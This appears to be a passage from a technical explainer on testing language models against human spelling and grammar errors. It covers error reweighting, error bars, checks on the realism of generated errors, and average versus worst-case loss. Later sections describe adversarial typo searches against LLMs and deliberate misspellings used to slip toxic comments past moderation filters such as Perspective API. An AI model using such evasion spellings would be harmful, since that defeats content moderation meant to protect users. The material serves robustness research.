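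Reweighting changes only the error mix. If the second group also makes fewer errors, the tester needs single-type results from a lower error rate, because a 5% rate can do much less than a sixth of the damage of a 30% rate. The method also assumes that errors of one type are alike in both groups. One group may usually leave out "the" where another adds it unnecessarily, and a single average for determiner errors can't reflect that difference. Reweighting also can't supply a result for an error type that the tester left out. For example, punctuation errors are 17% of the edits in Write & Improve, but their effect on WinoBias is unknown.

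When the second group matters, it makes sense to run a small mixture test with that group's shares to see how far off the estimate is.

### Reporting the uncertainty

If a model answers each item several times, its score on an item is a fraction instead of right or wrong, and the formula for counting losses and gains no longer applies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general version. Let *d*ᵢ be the clean score minus the score with errors on item *i*, and *d̄* the average over *n* items. The standard error of the robustness gap is

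√( Σ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ).

The tester can also generate several versions of each item, with the errors in different places. These versions aren't independent, since a question that is easy to misread with one typo is probably easy to misread with another. If *V* is the variance between items, *U* the average variance between versions of the same item, and *K* the number of versions, the variance of the gap is

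(*V* + *U*/*K*) / *n*.

If *V* is 0.03, *U* is 0.05 and there are 1,000 items, one version of each item gives a standard error of 0.89 points, and five versions give 0.63. Each additional version helps less, and even an unlimited number would leave 0.55. A tester who treated the five versions as 5,000 separate items would report 0.40, which is much too small. Averaging the versions of each item before applying the formula for *d*ᵢ gives the correct standard error.

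Treating related questions as independent can make standard errors much too small. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error for Anthropic models tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, after accounting for models' tendency to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, and avoids the problem by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired intervals that account for repeated answers to the same item, so testers don't have to write this code themselves.

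Marcuzzi and colleagues used a randomisation test. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program had a 50% chance of swapping each item's clean result with its result with errors, and then recalculated the average difference across all items. If errors had no effect, the labels would be arbitrary, and the swaps would often produce a difference as large as the observed one. The researchers called the observed difference significant when fewer than about 5% of the rounds produced one that large.

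They used a single random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, so all five models saw the same errors in the same places. This makes the models easier to compare, but a rise shared by all five is weaker evidence than the same rise in five separate experiments. Repeating the test with several seeds would show whether the result holds for other sets of errors.

The number of comparisons also matters. The single-type tests on DiscrimEvalGen involve 70 comparisons, covering five models at four error rates for three of the error types and two rates for verb errors. At the 5% level, three or four would look significant even if errors had no effect. Only determiner errors reached significance in these tests, for a few models at isolated rates, and that could easily be chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared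 Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which model is better need both pairing by question and a correction for the number of comparisons.

Finally, the weights come from a sample of writers, so the interval should include their uncertainty too. Neyman explained how to sample groups when sampling individuals is impractical. His example was Poland's census, whose records of 32 million people were bundled into 123,383 districts. Errors in a corpus are similarly bundled by writer, so resampling whole writers works here as it does for the uncertainty of an error rate. Each round also has to resample the test items with all their versions, then recompute the error shares and the weighted loss. The middle 95% of the results give an interval that accounts for both writers and items. Sampling writers probably adds little uncertainty with a corpus as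 large as FCE, but it could add a lot if the weights come from 50 or 100 essays.

Publishing each type's result beside the weighted total lets other people recalculate the total for their own users. In the word-order example with 200 and 800 errors, the tester would report a loss of 30% for word order (plus or minus 6.4 points), 2% for other errors (plus or minus 1.0) and 2.5% overall (plus or minus 1.0), along with the weights and the corpus they came from. Someone whose users' errors are 5% word-order mistakes could then calculate a loss of about 3.4% without running the model again.

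## Checking that generated errors resemble human ones

When researchers call generated errors "realistic", they can mean at least four things, and a tester can check each one separately:

1. *Plausibility*: people who read the errors believe that somebody could have made them.
2. *Matching profile*: the rate, types and positions of the errors agree with those in a corpus.
3. *Matching reaction*: models lose about as much accuracy with the generated errors as with natural ones.
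4. *Placement*: the errors fall at the points in a sentence where people would make them.

A program whose only change was to turn every fifth "the" into "teh" would produce errors that are plausible individually but have a very unrealistic overall distribution. Another program could exactly match the error rate and mix of error types in the FCE exam answers and still insert "the" before "she", which hardly any learner would do.

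For measuring a robustness gap, it matters most that the model reacts to generated errors as it does to human ones, because the gap is a measure of that reaction. This is also the hardest similarity to check, because the tester needs natural errors for comparison, and a tester who had plenty of them wouldn't need the generator. Testers therefore often have to rely on the other three checks instead.

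### Asking people

Zhao and colleagues used human ratings to compare MulTypo, their keyboard-based generator, with a naive generator that makes the same four kinds of typo but ignores the keyboard layout. For each language, they took 30 sentences from a translation benchmark and gave 15 to each generator, five at each of three typo rates (10, 40 and 70%). At least 15 raters per language marked every sentence as natural or unnatural.

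In English, the raters judged 10.00 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural on average, and only 4.79 of the naive generator's. MulTypo also did significantly better in ten other languages. The exception was Arabic, where it scored 6.00 and the naive generator 6.60. (The paper's text mentions seven languages, but its results cover twelve.)

So the keyboard layout does make typos look more human, at least outside Arabic, but it is harder to tell how human they look. Ten of each generator's 15 sentences had typo rates of 40% or 70%. Even the Czech learners, who had the highest error rate in Náplava and colleagues' table, made errors of all kinds in only 22% of tokens. The average ratings therefore mostly describe text that almost nobody would write, and ratings fell as the typo rate rose. Also, nine of the 15 raters for Georgian, and eight of the 15 each for Armenian and Bengali, were non-native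 speakers with basic skills in the language.

The study also included no sentences with human typos for comparison. MulTypo's typos would match human ones if raters called 10 out of 15 sentences with human typos natural, but would fall well short if raters called 14 of them natural.

To check *READIN*, their set of retyped Chinese test items, Si and colleagues showed two annotators 160 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence had a typist's errors and the other had errors from a program that swaps characters for others with the same sound. Asked which sentence was more likely to come from a real user, the annotators chose the typist's version 87.5% of the time. This design is easier to interpret than one without natural errors, because annotators would choose the typist's version about 50% of the time if the generator were perfect.

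The program probably lost because it changed single characters. For example, it replaced only the second character of the two-character Chinese word for "virus". Typists pick whole words from a list, so they tend to get the whole word wrong.

A language model can also rate the sentences, but this doesn't add much. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge them ten times, and its English scores favored MulTypo by 13.5 to 7.2. Ten runs of one model are closer to repeated ratings from one person than to ratings from ten people. Gemini also gave the naive generator's Armenian typos a score of 0.6, far below the 4.87 that people gave.

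Even perfect ratings couldn't validate an error distribution, because a rater judges whether somebody could have written a sentence, not how often people make each kind of error. MulTypo probably transposes letters too often, but each "mornign" looks plausible by itself. To notice the excess, a rater would have to count several hundred typos and already know what share of human typos are transpositions.

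Ratings can also lead testers to discard real errors because they look odd. One typist in *READIN* wanted the Chinese for "must try our best", typed only the initials *yjl*, and picked a phrase meaning "drug dosage" by mistake. The result looks bizarre unless the reader realizes that both phrases have the same initials.

### Comparing the profile with a corpus

To check a profile, the tester runs the generated text and its clean original through the program that labelled the corpus, then compares each error type's share of the errors with its share in the corpus. This is worth doing even for KaziText, which takes its probabilities from corpora, because its error classes overlap and some of its changes leave the sentence correct. Náplava and colleagues explain how they estimate each profile but don't report comparing KaziText's output with the corpus.

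A simple measure of how far apart two error mixes are is

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*ₕ − *q*ₕ|,

where *p*ₕ is the share of type *h* among the generated errors and *q*ₕ its share in the corpus. *D* is the fraction of errors that would have to change type for the mixes to agree. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no type in common.

Calculating *D* between groups of people shows what counts as close. Using the ten rows of error types given earlier for the learner corpora, *D* is 0.11 between FCE and Write & Improve, and 0.25 between FCE and NUCLE. A generator meant to imitate FCE should get well below 0.11, because otherwise the tester might as well have used errors from a different group of learners.

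The distance between generated and human errors is unlikely to reach zero, since even two halves of FCE with different writers in each will differ a little by chance. A fair test is to estimate the profile from one half, generate errors from it, and check whether they are further from the other half than the first half is. A significance test is less useful here because a program can generate millions of errors, enough to make even a trivial difference statistically significant.

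The same measure works for typos. Excluding transpositions, about 53% of the errors in Dhakal and colleagues' typing study were substitutions, 26% were omissions and 21% were insertions. The corresponding shares for MulTypo are 39%, 39% and 21%, so *D* is 0.14. MulTypo's share of insertions is about right, but it produces too many omissions and too few substitutions. This comparison is rough because the study may have counted transpositions under the other headings, and the typists went on to fix most of the errors it counted.

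The check also needs to count errors by their position in the word. Zhao and colleagues cite research showing that errors at the start of a word are rare, but MulTypo never makes any there. This may make the typos too easy, because a word is probably harder to recognise when its first letter is wrong.

### Comparing how models react

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model reacts to MulTypo as it does to errors people made. They took pairs of wrong and right words from WikiTypos, the collection of Wikipedia edits, and put the wrong words into the same benchmarks. The model was gemma-3-4b-it, a small open-weight model from Google, and the languages were English, German, French and Hindi. These are its scores at the lowest and highest typo rates:

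| Task | Naive, 10% | WikiTypos, 10% | MulTypo, 10% | Naive, 70% | WikiTypos, 70% | MulTypo, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 56.25 | 57.65 | 55.83 | 40.67 | 38.80 | 43.20 |
| Belebele (reading) | 74.83 | 73.07 | 76.58 | 56.20 | 52.65 | 61.85 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge) | 35.73 | 37.80 | 43.43 | 30.62 | 30.45 | 31.27 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 46.90 | 53.30 | 53.80 | 12.00 | 16.40 | 38.80 |
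| Flores200 (translation) | 35.47 | 35.20 | 35.35 | 24.21 | 22.47 | 29.68 |

Across the 15 comparisons, including those in the 40% condition, MulTypo's score is above those of both the naive generator and WikiTypos in 12, between them in two and below both in one. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that MulTypo's scores generally lie between the other two, which it takes as support for MulTypo's realism.

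The naive generator's score is closer to WikiTypos than MulTypo's in 11 of the 15 comparisons. At a 10% typo rate, both generators miss WikiTypos by an average of about 2.3 points. At 70%, the naive generator still misses by 2.3 points, while MulTypo misses by 8.8.

This doesn't prove that MulTypo is unrealistic, because WikiTypos is a doubtful standard. Zhao and colleagues note that it also contains edits that changed the meaning by replacing one word with another. Those edits would lower the scores with WikiTypos even if MulTypo imitated typos perfectly. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, and the paper doesn't specify whether the other two methods do. If they change numbers, that could explain much of the difference on mathematics at 70%, where the model scored 38.8 with MulTypo, 16.4 with WikiTypos and 12.0 with the naive generator.

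The best evidence for MulTypo is the mathematics result at a 10% typo rate, the rate closest to what people produce. MulTypo's score almost exactly matches that of WikiTypos (53.8 and 53.3), while the naive generator's is 46.9. But on general knowledge at the same rate, MulTypo is 5.6 points above WikiTypos, and the naive generator is only 2.1 points below it.

In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B scored lower with the naive generator's typos than with MulTypo's, and the difference was significant in reading and mathematics at every typo rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had seen typos like MulTypo's during training because people make them. That may be right, but the result would be the same if MulTypo's typos were simply milder, and this experiment included no natural errors to distinguish the two explanations.

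A better test would put natural and generated errors into the same items at the same rate, then calculate the difference between the two gaps item by item, with a confidence interval. A non-significant result from a small test isn't enough, since the true difference might still be large.

A model can also have the same overall accuracy on generated and human errors while failing different items. Si and colleagues tested the Chinese model RoBERTa-wwm on whether pairs of customer-service questions had the same meaning. When the questions contained typists' errors, its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 42.8% on pairs that did have the same meaning and rose from 65.8% to 81.9% on the others. Models learn to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning, and errors reduce the number of shared words, so the model classified more pairs as different. Depending on the proportion of each kind of pair, the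 same errors could make overall accuracy fall sharply, stay the same or even rise. So it helps to check which items a model fails, as well as how many.

### Test sets with natural errors

A tester who uses errors that people made doesn't need to check whether they resemble human ones. The tester can get such errors in several ways, but each allows less control than generating them.

Náplava and colleagues collected 2,223 sentences that Czech users had typed into the translation website reverso.net, as part of a project called FAUST. People then corrected every sentence and translated it into English, so a translation system can work from either the original or the corrected version. The BLEU scores were:

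| System | Original sentences | Corrected sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 | 7.6 |
| Trained on clean text and KaziText's errors | 47.0 | 50.5 | 3.5 |
| Trained on clean text, with a grammar corrector in front | 44.1 | 50.4 | 6.3 |

Training on KaziText's errors cut the loss by more than half and lowered the score on the corrected sentences by only 0.4 points. This is good evidence that the generated errors resemble natural ones in ways that affect a translation system.

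Still, generated errors can help in training even if they aren't accurate enough for testing. Checking whether KaziText predicts the 7.6-point gap would require adding generated errors to the corrected sentences at the original error rate and measuring the drop in performance again. Náplava and colleagues don't report doing this, but they have published both the sentences and the generator, so others could run the test.

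*READIN* works the other way round, from clean items to errors. Si and colleagues had three people retype each of about 10,500 test items, with each person using different software to convert typed sounds into characters. Three more people read each item aloud to a speech recogniser. The annotation was cheap, costing about 30,000 yuan, or roughly half a yuan per item per person.

Si and colleagues used recordings of the typing to trace the causes of the errors. In a sample of 240 items, 56% of the errors came from picking the wrong word off the list and 44% from typing the wrong sounds.

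However, the people in *READIN* were copying text, and they weren't allowed to correct mistakes or type slowly, which raised their error rate. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum speed of about 40 characters a minute may not reflect how people type, and that they didn't cover phones or tablets.

The method that takes the least work uses existing edits, so annotators don't have to write anything. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, took reading tests based on Wikipedia and looked up each passage in the article's edit history. They replaced the passage with the version after the next edit if it still contained the answer, and kept the questions the same.

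Most of these natural changes aren't errors. When Wu and colleagues sorted a sample by purpose, the most common kinds were copy-editing and adding detail. Since the "perturbed" passage is the later version, it will often be better written than the earlier one. The study therefore measures how models handle ordinary revisions rather than typos.

On the complete sets made from SQuAD, a well-known reading benchmark, none of 16 older models lost more than about 1.5% of its score. Wu and colleagues then built two smaller sets from questions on which these models had failed, and newer models lost between 4% and 28% on those. The edits in the smaller sets are just as natural, but because the questions were chosen for these failures, the larger losses don't show the effect of an average edit.

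Losses were larger on other benchmarks, even without such selection, averaging 22% on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. Some of that loss may come from invalid questions, because an edit can change a figure that the calculation depends on while the old answer still appears elsewhere in the passage. People checked 210 of the SQuAD cases that had made a model fail and could still find an answer in 86% of them, but Wu and colleagues don't report the same check for DROP.

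| Test set | Main cost | What the tester can't control |
|---|---|---|
| FAUST | A person corrects and translates every sentence | Error rate and mix, subject and difficulty of the sentences |
| *READIN* | Six people re-enter every item | Error mix, and how far copying at speed differs from ordinary typing |
| Wikipedia edits | Almost none, but the benchmark must come from Wikipedia | Whether a change is an error, how large it is, whether the model saw either version in training |

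None of them lets a tester raise the error rate from 5% to 10% while holding everything else constant, which is easy with a generator. A sensible compromise is to use the generator for the main test and check it against a few hundred natural items.

### Where the errors fall

The Wikipedia study also shows why the placement of errors matters. The edit left the sentence containing the answer unchanged for 71.5% of the answerable questions that models kept getting right, but for only 34.5% of those they got right before the edit and wrong after it. A generator that puts realistic errors in the wrong sentences could therefore badly misestimate the robustness gap.

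Gao, Salhan and colleagues (2025), in *BLiSS 1.0*, looked at placement within a sentence. They built sets of three sentences from learners' writing, such as:

- corrected: "There are a lot of benefits when we play sports."
- learner's error: "There are a lot of benefits when we play the sports."
- artificial error: "There are a lot of benefits when the we play sports."

Both errors are an unnecessary "the", in different positions. A program made the artificial errors, and ERRANT had to classify each one as the same type as the learner's error. After this and other checks, Gao and colleagues had 136,867 triplets, equal to 4.8% of the number of sentence pairs they started with.

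They then measured how surprising a language model finds each version, in bits per token:

−(1/*n*) Σ log₂ *p*(*w*ₜ | the tokens before it),

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p* the probability that the model gives to each token *w*ₜ. A lower number means a more expected sentence. Say that the learner's version scores 4.0 bits and the artificial one 4.5. Over 12 tokens the difference is 6 bits, so the model considers the learner's version 2⁶, or 64, times as probable.

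The best models assigned lower surprisal to the learner's version than to the artificial one in 66 to 67% of triplets, compared with 50% by chance. They ranked all three sentences in the expected order (corrected lowest, then learner's, then artificial) in 55 to 57% of triplets, compared with about 17% by chance. So an error's type doesn't fully describe it. Learners are much more likely to insert an extra "the" in some places than in others, and models trained on ordinary text detect this difference.

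The right places for errors may also depend on the writer's first language. A French-English model preferred the learner's version in 82% of triplets from French speakers, compared with 68% overall, possibly because French habits carry over into their English. But the results don't include scores for models not trained on French on the same triplets, so French speakers' errors may be easier for any model to tell from artificial ones.

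It's hard to say whether 67% is high, because there is no human score to compare it with. Gao and colleagues didn't ask people to choose between the two errors. Some of the artificial errors may also be ones that another learner could easily have made in the same position, and a good generator might avoid errors as clumsy as "the we". The triplets don't represent learners' errors in general either. Missing and unnecessary determiners make up about 30% of them, while determiner errors of all kinds make up only a little over a third of that share in FCE.

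The method would still be a useful check on a generator. A tester could replace the artificial errors with the generator's own, matched by type and sentence, and measure how often a model assigns lower surprisal to the learner's version. A result near 50% would mean that this model can't distinguish the generator's placement from a learner's. The check wouldn't cover typos, because Gao and colleagues excluded spelling errors, or show whether badly placed errors reduce a model's accuracy more. A more surprising sentence is probably harder to understand, but nobody seems to have measured how much of a robustness gap comes from placement alone.

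## How human errors differ from adversarial perturbations

A model can score well on a test with human errors and very poorly on an adversarial test of the same items. These results are consistent because the two tests estimate different quantities.

### Average-case and worst-case loss

Let *x*ᵢ be a clean item, and let ℓ(*x′*) be 1 if the model answers the version *x′* wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. Write *H*(*x′* | *x*ᵢ) for the probability that a writer from the chosen group who means to type *x*ᵢ actually types *x′*. This includes the chance of typing it without errors. The *average-case loss* over *n* items is

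*A* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σ *H*(*x′* | *x*ᵢ) ℓ(*x′*),

where the inner sum runs over everything the writer might type. The *worst-case loss* replaces that inner sum with a maximum over the set *S*ᵢ of versions that the tester allows:

*W* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ max ℓ(*x′*), with *x′* in *S*ᵢ.

Subtracting the model's loss on clean text from *A* or *W* gives the corresponding robustness gap.

If *S*ᵢ contains everything people might type, *W* can't be smaller than *A*. The proof takes two lines. Call the maximum for item *i* *M*ᵢ:

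Σ *H*(*x′* | *x*ᵢ) ℓ(*x′*) ≤ Σ *H*(*x′* | *x*ᵢ) *M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ, because the probabilities add up to 1.

Averaging both sides over the items gives *A* ≤ *W*.

The worst-case failure rate, *W*, is sure to be at least as high as the average failure rate on human errors, *A*, only if the adversary can make every error that people make. Tests often break this condition. Suppose an adversary may change only one letter and the model withstands every such change, so *W* is 0. People sometimes make four errors in a sentence or leave out a word. If the model fails on 5% of what they type, *A* is 5%, higher than *W*.

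The order can also fail when a search is incomplete. The baker question has 2,000 possible one-letter replacements, which a program can try one by one, but nearly 2 million ways to replace two letters. A search that tries only some of them may miss the failures, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on *W* and can fall below *A*.

### A sentence with 100 possible typos

If a model fails on two of the 100 possible single typos in a sentence, an adversary who can try them all will always make it fail, whereas a program that picks one uniformly at random will do so 2% of the time.

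The failure rate with human typos could vary widely, depending on how often people make the two typos that cause the model to fail. If both involve keys that are far apart, they might account for 0.1% of the typos people make in this sentence, and the model would fail on 0.1% of the versions with a typo. If one is a very common slip, the two might account for 15%. The uniform draw gives a failure rate of 2% in both cases, so the tester can't use it to distinguish them.

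These rates also apply only to writers who make a typo. If one writer in five does, the model fails for 0.02% of all writers in the first case and 3% in the second.

With 1,000 sentences like this one, the model's worst-case accuracy would be 0%, even though it would get 98% right with uniformly drawn typos. A half-hearted adversary would report something in between. Trying 20 different typos per sentence, picked at random, would find a failure in

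1 − (80 × 79)/(100 × 99) ≈ 36%

of the sentences. An adversarial score therefore depends on how hard somebody searched, as well as on the model.

### The worst of several human versions

Some scores lie between the average and the worst case even though people made all the errors. For *READIN*, the Chinese benchmark that three typists retyped, Si and colleagues report both the average over the three versions of each item and the worst of the three. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the second score counts an item as correct only if the model gets all three versions right. Here are the results for the typed versions, with RoBERTa-wwm on the first three tasks and another model, DG-SQL, on the last:

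| Task | Clean | Average of three | Worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising questions with the same meaning | 78.9 | 42.8 | 15.2 |
| Recognising questions with different meanings | 65.8 | 81.9 | 65.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 69.8 | 60.8 | 46.7 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 44.9 | 28.9 | 12.0 |

On the reading task, the model got all three versions right for 46.7% of the questions. If each version had an independent 60.8% chance of a right answer, that figure would be only 22.5%, so the model's failures cluster on the same questions. It no doubt gets some of these questions wrong on clean text too.

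Worst-of-several scores aren't comparable between tests with different numbers of typists, because each added typist is another chance for the model to fail. If each version fails independently 2% of the time, the worst of three fails 5.9% of the time and the worst of ten fails 18% of the time.

The typists didn't know or care what the models would do, so Si and colleagues are right that they aren't measuring worst-case attacks. The worst-of-three score is useful because a large difference between it and the average means that whether the model answers a question correctly often depends on who typed it.

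The main kinds of test compare as follows:

| Test | Who chooses the change? | Does the choice depend on the model? | Where do the edits fall? | What does a good score support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from a human error profile | Chance, with probabilities from a corpus | No | Where people make errors, as far as the profile captures this | This group's errors cost the model few answers |
| Uniform random draws | Chance | No | Evenly over the allowed changes | The model withstands most allowed changes |
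| Worst of several human versions | Typists, and then the tester keeps the worst result | Only after the typing | Where these typists made harmful errors | Most items survive the errors of several people |
| Search against the model | A program | Yes, throughout | Wherever they harm this model | This search found few failures |

Only a complete search, or a mathematical proof, would justify saying that no allowed change makes the model fail.

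### Keyboard slips chosen by search

Perturbations can't be sorted into human and adversarial by appearance, because ordinary-looking keyboard slips can be adversarial too. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) allowed only such slips: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, leaving one out, or adding a space. But a program tried many of them against a model and kept the ones that pushed it furthest towards failing to answer.

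They also drew slips at random from the same list, which separates the effect of the search from the effect of the slips. The table gives average accuracy with four edits per question on school mathematics (GSM8K), reasoning tasks (BBH) and general knowledge (MMLU).

| Model | Clean | Random slips | Searched slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 47.5 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
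| Vicuna-33B | 49.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 |

The random slips lowered Mistral's score by 2.6 points and the other two models' scores by less than 1 point each. The slips chosen by search lowered all three scores by between 8 and 12 points. (The paper reports a loss of 6.3 points for Gemma, but its averages give 8.3.) On school mathematics, four random slips lowered Mistral's score by 4.5 points, less than the 5.1 points lost to a single slip chosen by search.

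A person could make any one of these errors, but together they don't follow a human pattern. Nouns made up 48.9% of the edited words, and extra spaces were the most common edit. In the mathematics questions, the search was especially likely to edit words such as "many", "each" and "total". Gan and colleagues explain that these words carry much of the meaning. That makes them good targets for a search, but it is no reason to expect typists to mistype them more often.

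The extra spaces may also be more disruptive than the paper's description suggests. It describes them as additional spaces between words, which a reader would hardly notice, but its examples include "object ve" for "objective", where the space replaces a letter and splits the word in two.

The random slips aren't a sample of human errors either. The program was equally likely to pick any word or letter, like the uniform draw in the 100-typo example, so the 2.6 points for Mistral could be too high or too low for real typists.

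Vicuna's result differs from the other two because Gan and colleagues found its slips by searching against Mistral. They also tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on slips found against another model, using 100 questions from each benchmark. Averaged over tests with one, two, four and eight edits, ChatGPT lost 8.5 points on mathematics and about 6 on the other two benchmarks. GPT-4 lost only 3.5 and 2.3. Gan and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 understands text about as well as people do. That may be part of the reason, but the search didn't use GPT-4, so it couldn't select the slips that would hurt GPT-4 most, which would be much harder for it to handle.

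This problem affects everyone who uses R²ATA, the benchmark that Gan and colleagues built from these slips. Running a new model on it involves no search, and the score estimates neither that model's worst-case loss nor the average-case loss for any group of writers.

### When searched errors pass for human ones

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, classify R²ATA as "human-like noise", along with real misspellings from WikiTypos, a collection of Wikipedia edits. They tested six open-weight models on four sets of mathematics questions. With one answer per question, average accuracy was 68.8% on clean text, 66.9% with the typos R²ATA found by search and 60.6% with the WikiTypos misspellings.

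The real misspellings lowered scores by 8.2 points and the adversarial ones by 1.9. The rule that the worst case is never better than the average doesn't apply here, because Gan and colleagues made at most eight edits per question and didn't search against these six models. The Wikipedia misspellings were also far more frequent, at least in the paper's example, where about 22 of the 52 words in a question about a woman selling duck eggs are wrong. "She eats three for breakfast" has become "The eats three por breakfast", though none of the four kinds of slip could turn "She" into "The". The model concludes that the ducks eat the eggs.

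The 1.9-point drop comes from slips selected to harm other models, and the 8.2-point drop comes from real misspellings at a rate that hardly any writer reaches. Neither figure therefore estimates how much typists' errors would lower performance, even though both sets of errors are called "human-like".

Alavi and colleagues mainly tested whether asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer improves accuracy. With ten answers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 78.9% on clean text and from 60.6% to 70.2% on text with Wikipedia misspellings. But the gap between clean and misspelled text stayed about the same, at 8.2 points with one answer and 8.7 with ten. They suggest that the misspellings push the model towards the same wrong answer each time. Taking the most common answer removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but all ten attempts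 use the same misspelled text.

### Changing only the selection

To measure how much damage an adversarial search adds, a tester has to hold everything else constant. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both random and searched errors in translation. One random error per sentence in an article, preposition or noun number lowered the scores of standard translation models by 0.3 to 3.0 points on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Word-form errors that a program selected to reduce translation quality lowered scores by 2.6 to 5.1 points. But the program could change several words in a sentence, and it made different kinds of errors, so the selection may not account for all of the extra damage.

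*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) uses a better design, which compares adversarial edits with matched random ones. Chan and colleagues took 300 Wikipedia passages and picked 5% or 30% of the tokens in each at random. At each position, a program used the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the loss, to look for a replacement token that would make the passage harder to predict. If no candidate did, it kept the original token. For every replacement, the researchers made a control with a random token from the vocabulary at the same position. The two versions therefore have the same number of edits in the same places and differ only in how the program chose the new tokens.

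The measure is the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model. The table shows the results for all six models.

| Model | 5%, searched | 5%, random | 30%, searched | 30%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
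| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The searched tokens did more damage than random ones in every comparison, and they also changed the models' generated text more. With 5% of tokens replaced, the difference between the original and new output, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 to 0.26 for searched tokens and 0.18 for random ones.

Still, random tokens alone caused most of the damage. GPT-2's loss on clean text was 3.92, and replacing 5% of tokens raised it by 0.89 with random tokens and 1.46 with searched ones. Random tokens therefore produced about 61% of the rise that searched tokens did, whereas Gan and colleagues' random keyboard slips produced only 22% of Mistral's loss in accuracy and an even smaller share for the other models. One likely reason is that a random token is usually nonsense in its context, while a random keyboard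 slip is often harmless. Another is that Gan and colleagues' search could choose which words to damage, which Chan and colleagues deliberately ruled out in theirs.

These models are small, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and the edits are token swaps instead of typos. The loss also seems to include the replaced tokens. If so, part of the rise occurs because strange tokens are hard to predict, which need not mean that the model misunderstands the rest of the text. Nobody appears to have run the same matched comparison with human typos and a question benchmark, although the design would carry over easily. A program would misspell the same word in two copies of a question, using a human typo in one and a typo found by adversarial search in the other, and compare the answers.

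Typos can also raise a model's loss more than adversarial perturbations do. In the study, keyboard typos in 5% of characters raised GPT-2's loss to 5.91, more than searched replacements of 5% of tokens did. These rates represent very different amounts of error, because typos in 5% of characters would damage about 23% of five-letter words. An adversary limited to changing 5% of tokens can't produce most of those texts.

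### Misspellings people write on purpose

Some people deliberately misspell words so that a moderation filter won't recognise them. Because these misspellings are intentional but made by people, they differ from both typical human errors and typical program-generated perturbations.

Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built the *NoisyHate* test by taking toxic comments from a public dataset and replacing one word in each with an altered spelling that people had used on social media. They chose the word by using a classifier to estimate which words most affected the toxicity verdict. They also raised the chance of selecting rarer kinds of alteration to make the set more varied. The test therefore uses human spellings but doesn't reproduce where people alter words or how often they use each kind of alteration.

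Paid raters then checked whether a person would plausibly have written each altered word, and 1,339 of the original 2,120 sentences remained. The raters' instructions list "coll" for "cool" as a change that a human is unlikely to have written, although typists often make such errors. The instructions count only deliberate changes as human-written, which excludes the errors that a typing corpus would contain.

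All the comments are toxic, so accuracy is the share a filter catches. Perspective API, a moderation service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, caught 81.4% of the clean comments and 67.2% of the altered ones. It was the most robust system tested, and the next best caught 55.7% of the altered comments. Correcting the spelling first would help only partly, since the best of four spellcheckers restored 75.5% of the altered sentences.

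The habits of people who evade filters depend on the filter, which makes it difficult to treat them as another group of writers, estimate their profile and calculate an average-case loss. Ye and colleagues gave Perspective API four altered sentences that earlier researchers had used to fool it. The alterations had brought the toxicity scores down to between 0.07 and 0.27, but by 2022 the same sentences scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Once a spelling stops working, people trying to evade the filter have a reason to try another. Updating a model doesn't change the slips typists make, so a profile of typing errors should stay useful for much longer.

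### The case for each kind of test

The best argument for worst-case tests is that random draws often miss rare failures. If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 messages with errors, a tester needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. A worst-case search might find one in minutes. The failure may well be worth finding, because a service that receives 10 million such messages daily would run into it about 1,000 times a day.

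When a system is under attack, how often people make a given error by accident hardly matters. Someone who wants to get past a moderation filter needs only one spelling that works and can reuse it, even if ordinary typists would produce that spelling only once in a million words.

A worst-case result is easy to misread. Eight errors per question, chosen by adversarial search, cut Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 43.7% to 19.2%. A company that took this as a forecast of how the model would perform for customers would probably reject it, even though four random errors lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points. A good worst-case result is also hard to interpret, because a better search might have found more failures.

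Average-case tests estimate the harm to ordinary users, for example as wrong answers per thousand messages. A company can use that number to compare two models or to decide whether to put a spellchecker in front of the model. Average-case tests are usually more relevant than adversarial ones for a homework helper or a customer-service chatbot, because most users want the system to work.

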